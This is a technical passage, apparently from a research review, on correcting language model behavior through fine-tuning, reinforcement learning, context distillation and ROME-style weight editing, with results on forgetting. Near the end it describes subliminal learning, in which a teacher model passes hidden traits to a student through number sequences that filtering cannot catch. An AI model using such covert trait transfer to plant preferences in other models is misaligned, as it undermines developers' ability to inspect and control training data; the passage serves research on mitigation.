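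More aggressive training usually makes a model learn more and forget more, so comparing one run of each method would be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, then compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

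In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-weight model raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering that average.

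### Forgetting and the KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the base model π₀ and the changed model π, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

average over x of KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

This is useful in practice because a developer can calculate it during training without any data from older tasks.

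They needed hundreds of complete training runs to test the relation, so they built a small artificial task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the image, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They first trained a small network to do this task and to recognize items of clothing. Then they fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

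Each method had about 500 runs, and all the results lay close to one curve. In the digit task, a quadratic function of the KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. Other measures did much worse. R² was between 0.34 and 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved, and 0.52 and 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activations. In the language models, where forgetting and the KL divergence are both harder to estimate, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71.

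If the relation is causal, supervised fine-tuning should forget little when its labels require little change. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with oracle labels, drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, where any even digit counts as correct, the base network gives a probability of 0.1 to the answer 0, a total of 0.7 to the other even digits, and 0.2 to the odd digits. The oracle removes the odd digits and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8, so KL(new‖base) is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Labeling every even digit as 0 would also be completely accurate, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

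Supervised fine-tuning on oracle labels retained more of the clothing task than reinforcement learning did, at the same accuracy on the digits. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between the digits and the clothing task. So in this task, the distribution of the labels mattered more than the algorithm.

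### Why on-policy training stays close to the base model

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain its smaller changes. It uses the model's own answers, and it also lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task with four training methods:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
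|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

GRPO is the reinforcement learning method from the paper's main experiments, and 1–0 Reinforce amounts to supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the current model. Both methods in the top row caused little forgetting and small KL divergence, while the two in the bottom row caused more forgetting. Whether a method also used wrong answers made little difference, so the important factor was the source of the answers.

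The mathematics for a single prompt is short. Let P be the probability that the base model's answer is correct, and let q be any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π₀ restricted to correct answers) − ln P

The second term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. Sampling from the model and keeping the correct answers produces this distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to the always-correct model closest to the starting point, if the set of models the network can represent has a suitable shape. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. The theorem also defines "closest" by KL(π‖π₀), whereas their best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π).

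This formula implies a minimum change for any correction. If a model gives bare code 10 percent of the time, getting it to always do so requires a divergence of at least ln 10, or about 2.3, on those prompts. On-policy training avoids changes beyond this minimum, such as adopting another model's style. C3PO gets some of the same benefit because the base model revises its own answers.

Most factual corrections leave much less room for this advantage. If the only acceptable answer is "London" and the base model gives it a probability of 0.001, there is only one target distribution, and the model would produce an answer that earns a reward only about once in a thousand attempts. The evidence for on-policy training therefore applies mainly to corrections that many answers would satisfy, while LocFT-BF was tested on corrections with one fixed answer.

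Training answers also become outdated as the model changes. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training prompts once, kept the correct answers, and fine-tuned on them. This still caused a lot of forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data caused only mild forgetting or none, and took much less computation than generating them at every step.

The fit between teacher and student seems to matter too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. But the two students also differed in other ways, including whether they had already received instruction training.

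### Exceptions to the KL relation

Other experiments found a less regular relation between KL divergence and forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that the relation did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence and lost instruction-following on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each comparison included only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, even though its KL divergence was larger.

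One likely reason is that this KL divergence is measured on the wrong inputs, since forgetting happens on old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a standard inequality to derive a bound for those tasks. For a task scored between 0 and 1, the average score can fall by at most √(KL/2), where KL compares the old and new models' whole answers on that task's prompts. If this divergence is 0.02, the average score can fall by at most 0.1.

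Divergence on the new task is only a proxy for how much the model changes on old tasks, which also depends on how much the tasks' gradients overlap. When several methods are trained on the same task, as in the digit experiments, a larger shift on that task probably means a larger shift elsewhere. This may not hold when comparing new tasks whose gradients overlap differently with those of the old tasks. A developer who wants to protect a particular behavior should measure divergence on prompts that elicit it.

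### Learning rate as an alternative explanation

Two papers from late 2026 dispute the importance of on-policy training. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out that comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change several things at once, including the loss and the amount of information in each example. They distilled an eight-billion-weight Llama teacher into a one-billion-weight student and varied only the source of the answers, the direction of the KL loss, and the learning rate.

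At a learning rate of 0.00001, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers made little difference by comparison. When the loss was KL(teacher‖student), the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting and left accuracy on the new task about the same. On-policy answers, which the student writes, did help students with harder versions of an arithmetic task.

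Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary fine-tuning. Developers often choose settings by performance on the new task alone. In one tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points of earlier ability. When they repeated, with different settings, the MMLU experiment in which Chen and colleagues had found severe forgetting, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on MMLU with essentially no loss on other tasks.

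They then chose the settings with the highest sum of new and retained ability. They compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which the teacher is the model itself with an example answer in its prompt.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
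| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were close on the first two tasks, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam. It gained 18.5 points there, compared with only 7.3 for supervised fine-tuning, when Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates.

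These results weaken the claim that off-policy training inevitably causes severe forgetting, but they don't fully explain the findings of *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues had already varied the learning rate and batch size and compared the best trade-offs. Both accounts could be partly right if a low learning rate also keeps the model's outputs close to the base model's. How far the weights move doesn't seem to explain the forgetting, because Joshi and colleagues found no clear difference in that distance between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it.

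Batch size needs some care, because Yang and colleagues found that larger batches protected general ability, while Joshi and colleagues did well with smaller batches and low learning rates. Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the loss of general ability appeared on tests where the model writes out an answer, such as coding and mathematics, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A developer who checks only multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore choose settings that do more damage than the scores show.

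### A mathematical model of forgetting

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) simplify the problem by treating a model's behavior as a mixture of an old component, with weight β, and a new one, with weight 1 − β. The goal is a mixture that keeps a share α of the old behavior. To isolate the effect of the training objective, they assume at first that both components are already correct and only β can change.

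Supervised fine-tuning on new data minimizes KL(new data‖model). If the two components never produce the same output, this loss is

−ln(1 − β)

The new data contain no examples of the old behavior, so any probability β that the model keeps for it raises the loss. The loss is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero only when β is zero. Training therefore removes the old behavior completely, even though the model already represents both behaviors perfectly.

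The on-policy objective in this theory is KL(model‖target), where the target is the desired mixture. It is smallest at β = α, so the old behavior keeps its share. If the old component is already correct, the force that could distort it is also small when the components are far apart. For two bell curves with centers δ standard deviations apart, the bound on this force contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.14 for δ = 4 and 0.0003 for δ = 8.

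The theory agrees with *RL's Razor* that training on outside answers can discard old behavior and that on-policy updates can leave it nearly unchanged, but it doesn't fully explain the experiments. The theory's on-policy target already includes the old behavior, while Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty that would build the base model into the target. Its result for supervised fine-tuning describes the end point of unlimited training, so it is compatible with little forgetting after two passes at a low learning rate. The theory also doesn't include prompts, so its single weight β cannot represent a correction that should remove the old behavior on prompts in scope and keep it on all others.

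The theory gives a more direct result about replay, the mixing of old behavior examples into the training data. If a fraction λ of the data shows the old behavior, supervised fine-tuning settles at β = λ instead of zero. The old examples must be in the data the model learns from, because adding a fixed share of old behavior to the model's output during training leaves the learned β at zero.

Experiments with language models support the use of replay. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adapters left a 14-billion-weight model performing worse than one with 1.5 billion. Mixing in text similar to the model's earlier training data and adding a KL penalty for moving away from the base model almost eliminated the forgetting and only mildly reduced learning of the new task. The near-scope and unrelated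 prompts in C3PO are a form of replay for a single correction.

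## Can a model be trained to act as if a corrective prompt were always there?

A corrective prompt may make a model behave roughly as desired, as long as the prompt stays in place. Context distillation, introduced in the first section, uses the prompted model as the teacher and the same model without the prompt as the student. Once training has made the student's answers match the teacher's, the developer can leave the prompt out.

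### The training objective

Let c be the corrective prompt. Let π₀(·|x, c) be the base model's distribution over answers to question x with that prompt, and π_θ(·|x) the student's distribution without it. The standard version, as Charakorn and colleagues formulate it, minimizes

average over x of KL( π₀(·|x, c) ‖ π_θ(·|x) )

The average should cover many different questions, because training on a single question can teach the student that one answer without making it able to use the prompt's content on other questions.

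This is the forward KL divergence because the teacher's distribution comes first. The reverse KL puts the student's distribution first, and the two directions penalize different errors. Suppose the prompt contains the Python rule from the first section, and for some coding question the teacher gives a bare loop 49 percent of the time, a bare one-line solution 49 percent, and code with an explanation 2 percent. The table compares two imperfect students.

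| | Bare loop | Bare one-liner | Code with explanation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student B | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favors student A, which gives both of the teacher's usual answers but breaks the rule 40 percent of the time. Reverse KL favors student B, which follows the rule as reliably as the teacher but almost never gives one of those answers. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when training doesn't make the student match the teacher exactly.

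### Training on the student's own text

In the standard version, the teacher writes the answers that the student trains on. Ye and colleagues point out that the student learns to continue the teacher's text, but when deployed it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Their method, On-Policy Context Distillation (OPCD), repeats four steps.

1. The student answers a batch of questions without the prompt.
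2. The teacher receives the prompt, the question and the student's answer. At each position in that answer, it computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The loss is the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, averaged over positions. To save computation, it includes only the 256 tokens that the student considers most likely at each position.
4. A gradient step changes the student. The teacher's weights stay frozen.

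Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts that earlier researchers optimized for particular tasks. The medical prompt calls for accurate, evidence-based answers with a rationale. The safety prompt is for judging whether a text is offensive or hateful. Its instructions are to separate fact from opinion, take account of sarcasm and emotional tone, consider several viewpoints, and give a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 test questions for each prompt.

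| Prompt | Model | No prompt | Prompt in context | Distilled on teacher's text | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

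Surprisingly, the distilled models scored higher than the prompted model they were supposed to imitate. This may be partly because each score averages the three checkpoints with the best test results. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same method with prompts optimized for each model, but averaged the last three checkpoints. In seven of their eight medical and safety comparisons, the distilled model scored slightly below the prompted base model. Some of the improvement in the Llama-3.2-3B safety result could also come from learning the required answer format. The model scored 30.7 percent without a prompt, well below chance for yes-or-no questions, so it may often have failed to answer in that format.

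### Effects outside the distilled task

Ye and colleagues measured instruction following with the benchmark IFEval, but only after distilling prompts for mathematics and two text games. Those prompts contained notes that a model had written about earlier problems. In the runs with the most helpful notes, IFEval scores fell by 0.5 to 1.9 points after training on the teacher's text and by 0.4 to 0.6 points with OPCD. Both drops were largest after training on the game Frozen Lake, where the IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 65.4 with the teacher's text and to 66.7 with OPCD.

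The safety-prompt experiment measured medical accuracy instead, using a Qwen teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. OPCD kept the student's accuracy near its starting level, about 4 points higher than training on the teacher's text did.

On-policy distillation didn't protect other abilities as well in the experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues. They distilled a medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on the safety questions throughout training. Safety accuracy fell substantially, with and without the prompt. The other study used a different model, trained on the safety task and tested on the medical one, and ran for 50 steps instead of 100, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

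None of these tests covers near-scope inputs. For example, the medical prompt asks for a rationale with every answer, but the tests wouldn't show whether the distilled model also adds one when a user asks for a quick recipe.

### Demonstrations in the teacher's prompt

A developer can also use this approach when the correction is a set of examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the on-policy method described in the previous section that Joshi and colleagues tested. For each training question, the teacher's prompt includes an expert answer and asks the teacher to respond in its own words. The student answers without seeing the expert answer, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's. The derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice.

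Putting an expert answer in the prompt changes what the model can do more than how it writes. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 percent of problems by itself and 100 percent with the expert answer in its prompt. The prompted model's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the expert answers. The table compares direct fine-tuning with SDFT on three tasks. The base model's IFEval score was 74.3.

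| New task | Base accuracy | Fine-tuning: accuracy | SDFT: accuracy | Fine-tuning: IFEval | SDFT: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 35.3 | 66.8 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 49.8 | 71.9 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 56.6 | 72.3 |

These figures probably overstate SDFT's advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by performance on the new task alone. When Joshi and colleagues later also counted retained ability, they found only small differences on chemistry and tool use.

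SDFT was also good at adding new facts. The researchers trained the model on questions about natural disasters in 2025, after its original training data ended. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98 percent and fine-tuning scored 80 percent. The teacher's prompt included both the source article and a worked answer. Without the worked answer, strict accuracy on the direct questions fell from 89 to 75 percent.

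The researchers also trained students on fixed answers from the same teacher, to separate the teacher's contribution from that of on-policy training. On tool use, these students did better than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than those trained with SDFT. SDFT, the on-policy version, took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long.

The method depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but better by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. It also had trouble with large changes in style, such as making a model reason step by step when it did not already do so. Some student models learned to begin their answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although their prompts contained no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the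 loss mostly removed this habit, but Shenfeld and colleagues call it a heuristic fix.

### Producing the weight change in one pass

All these methods need a new training run for every prompt. Doc-to-LoRA, by Charakorn and colleagues, avoids this with a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs a weight change for the base model. The base model processes a text once, and the hypernetwork turns the resulting activations into a low-rank adapter of rank 8. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts with questions about them, minimizing the forward KL divergence between the base model with the text in its prompt and the same model with only the adapter.

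For Gemma-2-2B, producing an adapter took less than a second. Ordinary context distillation took about 40 seconds when it trained on the test question, and more than 100 seconds when it first had to generate practice questions. The adapted model answered questions about short passages 82.5 percent as well as the base model did with the passage in its prompt. On two sets of longer documents, it did only about 50 percent as well, similar to a model trained by ordinary distillation with 25 generated questions.

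The adapter also interfered with unrelated questions. In one test, Charakorn and colleagues replaced the passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked factual questions that the sentence couldn't help with. The base model with this sentence in its prompt scored 0.201 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. Ordinary distillation of the sentence scored 0.211, but Doc-to-LoRA scored 0.096. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the text it has just processed, because this was always true in training. Adding irrelevant questions to its training data might help, but they didn't test this.

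Another of their experiments is closer to a behavioral correction. They put the question, along with an instruction to output only the answer, into the adapter and left the passage in the prompt. The adapted model's replies contained 59 percent of the words in the correct answers on average, but only about 4 percent of the words in its replies belonged to the answer. It had kept some of the question's content and mostly lost the instruction about format. The hypernetwork had trained on documents rather than instructions, so a version trained on instructions might do better.

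### What happens when the prompt returns

A distilled model may encounter its original prompt again, for example when a developer forgets to remove it or a user repeats the instruction, and this can make the model less accurate. When Wang, Chen and colleagues put the prompt back after on-policy distillation, accuracy fell noticeably in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8 percent of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3 percent with it. With the prompt, it missed 15.7 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

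The training objective compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with the prompt, so the student never receives the prompt during training. Its behavior with the prompt still changes, because the student uses the same weights with or without the prompt.

The researchers first tried adding a loss term that trains the student to match the teacher when the prompt is present too. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the prompt then dropped sharply early in training before recovering. A different term, which they call No-Context Anchoring, worked better:

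β × KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_θ(·|x, c) )

This term penalizes the student for answering differently with and without the prompt. Only the answers with the prompt receive gradients, so the answers without it serve as a fixed reference. Llama-3.2-3B then scored 75.3 percent on medical questions with the prompt and 74.7 percent without it. Across the 14 combinations, the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was added fell by an average of 7.2 points.

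Anchoring can also remove useful effects of the prompt. In one version of Frozen Lake, the student trained without anchoring won 73.4 percent of games without the prompt and 86.5 percent with it, so it had not yet learned everything useful from the prompt. With anchoring, the student won 74.5 percent without the prompt and 70.1 percent with it. All the experiments used a single training seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

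### Forgetting caused by the teacher's targets

Even with on-policy training, the teacher can introduce unnecessary changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Denser ≠ Better* by comparing SDPO with GRPO. SDPO is a close relative of SDFT whose teacher is given feedback or solutions. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, uses only a score for each whole answer.

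Researchers used SDPO and GRPO to train models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO learned mathematics faster, scoring 56.4 percent on competition problems after the first stage, compared with 44.7 for GRPO and 32.7 for the base model. After all four stages, SDPO's score on those problems had fallen to 34.4 percent, and its tool-use score was 9.9 percent, below the base model's 48.9. GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

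After a single stage of training, performance usually improved on tasks very similar to the training task and on very different ones. The largest losses were on moderately similar tasks, such as graduate-level science questions after mathematics training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that these tasks are close enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit. Corrections may affect near-scope inputs in the same way, although the study didn't test any corrections.

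Their theoretical explanation extends the previous section's formula for the smallest necessary change to teachers that are sometimes wrong. Let T be the distribution over answers that the teacher's targets lead to, and let Q be the distribution closest to the base model π₀ among all those with the same success rate as T. Q changes the balance between correct and incorrect answers but keeps the relative frequencies within each group. For any question,

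KL(T‖π₀) = KL(Q‖π₀) + KL(T‖Q)

The last term measures change that isn't needed for success. For example, it is large if a teacher that has seen one code snippet always repeats it, even though other versions would be equally good. The student learns this preference too, and the extra divergence may cause more forgetting, though greater divergence doesn't always do so.

Updating the teacher can make the problem worse. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the teacher can pick up an odd habit from the student and then train the student toward it. SDPO's performance collapsed to near zero after the third task when the teacher moved 5 percent of the way toward the student at every step. Ye and colleagues also found that training with a frozen teacher gave a score of 53.9 percent on the game Sokoban, compared with 18.8 percent when the teacher was identical to the current student. Shenfeld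 and colleagues preferred a slowly moving average of the student's weights, because a frozen teacher doesn't benefit from what the student learns. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had some success with a compromise, copying the student into the teacher every ten steps and keeping the teacher fixed in between.

### Lost self-correction in thinking models

Learning from a teacher that already knows the answer is a particular problem for thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a full solution to each mathematics problem and had it score the student's reasoning. All five trained models did worse on three competition tests. Qwen3-8B fell from 63.5 to 57.8 percent, Qwen3-1.7B from 37.2 to 30.8, and OLMo-7B only from 61.2 to 60.4.

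Qwen3-1.7B's score rose to 39.2 percent when it learned through on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3-8B teacher that was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0 percent when the same teacher was also given the solution. On-policy distillation was therefore not the cause by itself. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution.

A likely reason is that a teacher with the solution has little need to stop and reconsider. Kaur and colleagues had two teachers score the same reasoning, one with the solution and one without. In one passage that led to the correct answer, the student had written "but" to question its previous step. The teacher with the solution gave this word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did, so training pushed the student away from using it. A student trained with such a teacher wrote "wait" 2.5 times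 per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. These students did well when they had to answer briefly, and lost accuracy mainly when they had room for long reasoning. Kaur and colleagues say their evidence doesn't establish that losing self-correction is the main cause.

This failure may matter less for a fixed corrective prompt, because a rule such as "give only code" is the same for every question and the student's weights can store it. A solution is different for every problem, so the student has no access to the information the teacher has. Wang, Chen and colleagues distilled general advice on solving mathematics problems into two thinking models, and accuracy rose slightly, from 75.8 to 77.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. They also allowed much longer answers during training than Kaur and colleagues did, so the type of prompt may not be the only reason for the better result.

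### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher can also pass on traits that its answers don't visibly express. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it with variations in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. The teacher receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
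2. It continues thousands of number sequences, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before. This is context distillation on questions unrelated to the prompt, and reading the training data wouldn't reveal what the student will learn.

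The formula from the second section suggests why this could happen when teacher and student share a base model. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. Their outputs on any input x then differ by about ∇f(x) · Δ. With squared error, a gradient step toward the teacher's output moves the student's weights by η × (∇f(x) · Δ) × ∇f(x). The inner product of this movement with Δ is η × (∇f(x) · Δ)², which is never negative. So even a step on number sequences moves the student's weights partly toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The argument doesn't hold for a student with a different base model, because its gradients are different. For a prompted teacher, the argument also requires the prompt to act like a small weight change.

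*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning occurs most consistently when both models derive from the same base model, but that it can also occur between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in other ways. It depended on the rank of the low-rank adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. They trained one Qwen student, using Qwen's default system prompt, on sequences from a teacher that loved wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers with the default system prompt but only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably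 in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports the effect in models that process images, and the transfer grew stronger with more training data from the teacher. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), hidden traits can survive paraphrasing of the data and even pass through text whose meaning contradicts them, so filtering by meaning may not be enough.

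Context distillation normally uses the same base model for teacher and student, which favors this transfer. If a corrective prompt makes the teacher more formal or more cautious in general, the student could learn that too, even from answers in which a reader sees only the intended correction. Training all the weights may reduce the risk, but the evidence comes from experiments on animal preferences in small models.

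### The prompted teacher's precision

The objective trains the student to match the teacher on every training question, including questions where the teacher applies the correction by mistake. Suppose a model with the Python rule in its prompt answers 40 percent of conceptual questions about Python with only code. A student that matches it perfectly will do the same. The objective doesn't distinguish these answers from correct uses of the rule, so the student can be only as precise as the prompted teacher, apart from accidental differences. This is a serious limit for models that overgeneralize prompted rules, like the older model that Stephan and colleagues used.

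If a developer leaves the conceptual questions out of training, the student may still extend the rule to them from the coding questions. The developer can instead use the model with the prompt as the teacher for questions in scope, and the base model without it for the rest. Stephan and colleagues did something similar when they added protected prompts to context distillation, though this weakened the correction somewhat. The student's precision then depends both on the teacher and on how well the developer sorts the questions.

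The developer can measure the teacher's precision before training by running the near-scope tests meant for the final model on the base model with the corrective prompt. If the prompted model fails them, rewording the prompt takes much less time and compute than another training run.

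## How do direct edits rewrite a chosen weight matrix?

Direct weight editing uses a formula to calculate the change to a chosen matrix, whereas fine-tuning and distillation change weights through many small gradient steps. ROME and MEMIT, both from 2022, introduced formulas that many later editing methods adapt.

### A matrix as a store of keys and values

The down-projection W is the last matrix of a layer's MLP. For each token, it maps a long vector to the output that the layer adds to the token's representation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* treats W as a memory. The vector k that enters W is a key, and the output Wk is the value stored under it. When the model processes the last token of "Selma Kurz", the key represents the singer and the value contains some of her properties, such as working in Vienna. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the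 end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

The evidence for this picture came from causal tracing, which uses three runs of the model.

1. The model processes a factual prompt normally, and the researcher records all its internal activations.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the subject's name, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. The model processes the noisy prompt again, but the researcher restores selected activations from the first run and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

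Noise lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent on 1,000 facts that the model otherwise completed correctly. Restoring the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last token of the subject raised this probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs there raised it by only 1.6. The strongest effects were in the middle layers.

### A ROME edit step by step

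Suppose the edit must make the model complete "Selma Kurz worked in the city of" with "London".

1. To find the key k\*, ROME runs the model on several short random texts that end in "Selma Kurz" and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name.
2. To find the value v\*, it leaves the weights alone and adjusts W's output at that token by gradient descent until the model answers "London". A KL penalty keeps the predictions after "Selma Kurz is a" close to the original ones, so that Kurz remains a singer.
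3. ROME then changes W so that it maps k\* to v\* exactly, with as little disturbance as possible to what W does with other keys.

The third step is a least-squares problem. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the old keys, V the matrix of their values, and Ŵ the edited version of W. The task is to

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ( k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* )

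The first factor, v\* − Wk\*, is the gap between the desired output and the current one. C is KKᵀ, which measures how large each entry of the keys tends to be and which entries tend to be large together. The model's stored keys are unknown, so ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text. The scale of C cancels out of the update. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

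The derivation assumes that W already fits the old keys as well as possible, so WC = VKᵀ. The constraint Ŵk\* = v\* adds one term to this equation, giving ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The constraint then determines Λ.

An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds. Across 7,500 separate CounterFact edits, efficacy was 100 percent and generalization was 96.4 percent, while locality fell from 78.1 to 75.4 percent.

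### How much of an edit reaches other keys

The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k:

change in output = (v\* − Wk\*) × ( k\*ᵀC⁻¹k ) / ( k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* )

The edit changes the matrix's output for every key by the same vector, multiplied by a number that depends on how much the key overlaps with k\*. Without the covariance correction C⁻¹, this number is the cosine of the angle between the two keys, provided they have equal length. If Leibniz's key has a cosine of 0.3 with Kurz's, Leibniz also receives 30 percent of the change that moves Kurz to London. Later layers determine whether that is enough to change the model's answer about Leibniz.

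The effect of the covariance term depends on which entries the two keys overlap in. For example, the keys (0.55, 0.84, 0) and (0.55, 0, 0.84) each have length 1, have a cosine of 0.3, and overlap only in the first entry. Suppose that in ordinary text the three entries are uncorrelated and the second and third each have an average square of 1.

| Average square of the shared entry in ordinary text | Share of the change that reaches the other key |
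|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 81% |

The formula changes the shared entry little if many keys use it, because changing it would affect a lot of other text. If few keys use it, the formula concentrates the update there, so those keys receive most of the change. This minimizes the average squared change over the Wikipedia sample, but it can increase side effects on near-scope inputs. For example, the keys for people who worked in Vienna might share a direction that few other keys use.

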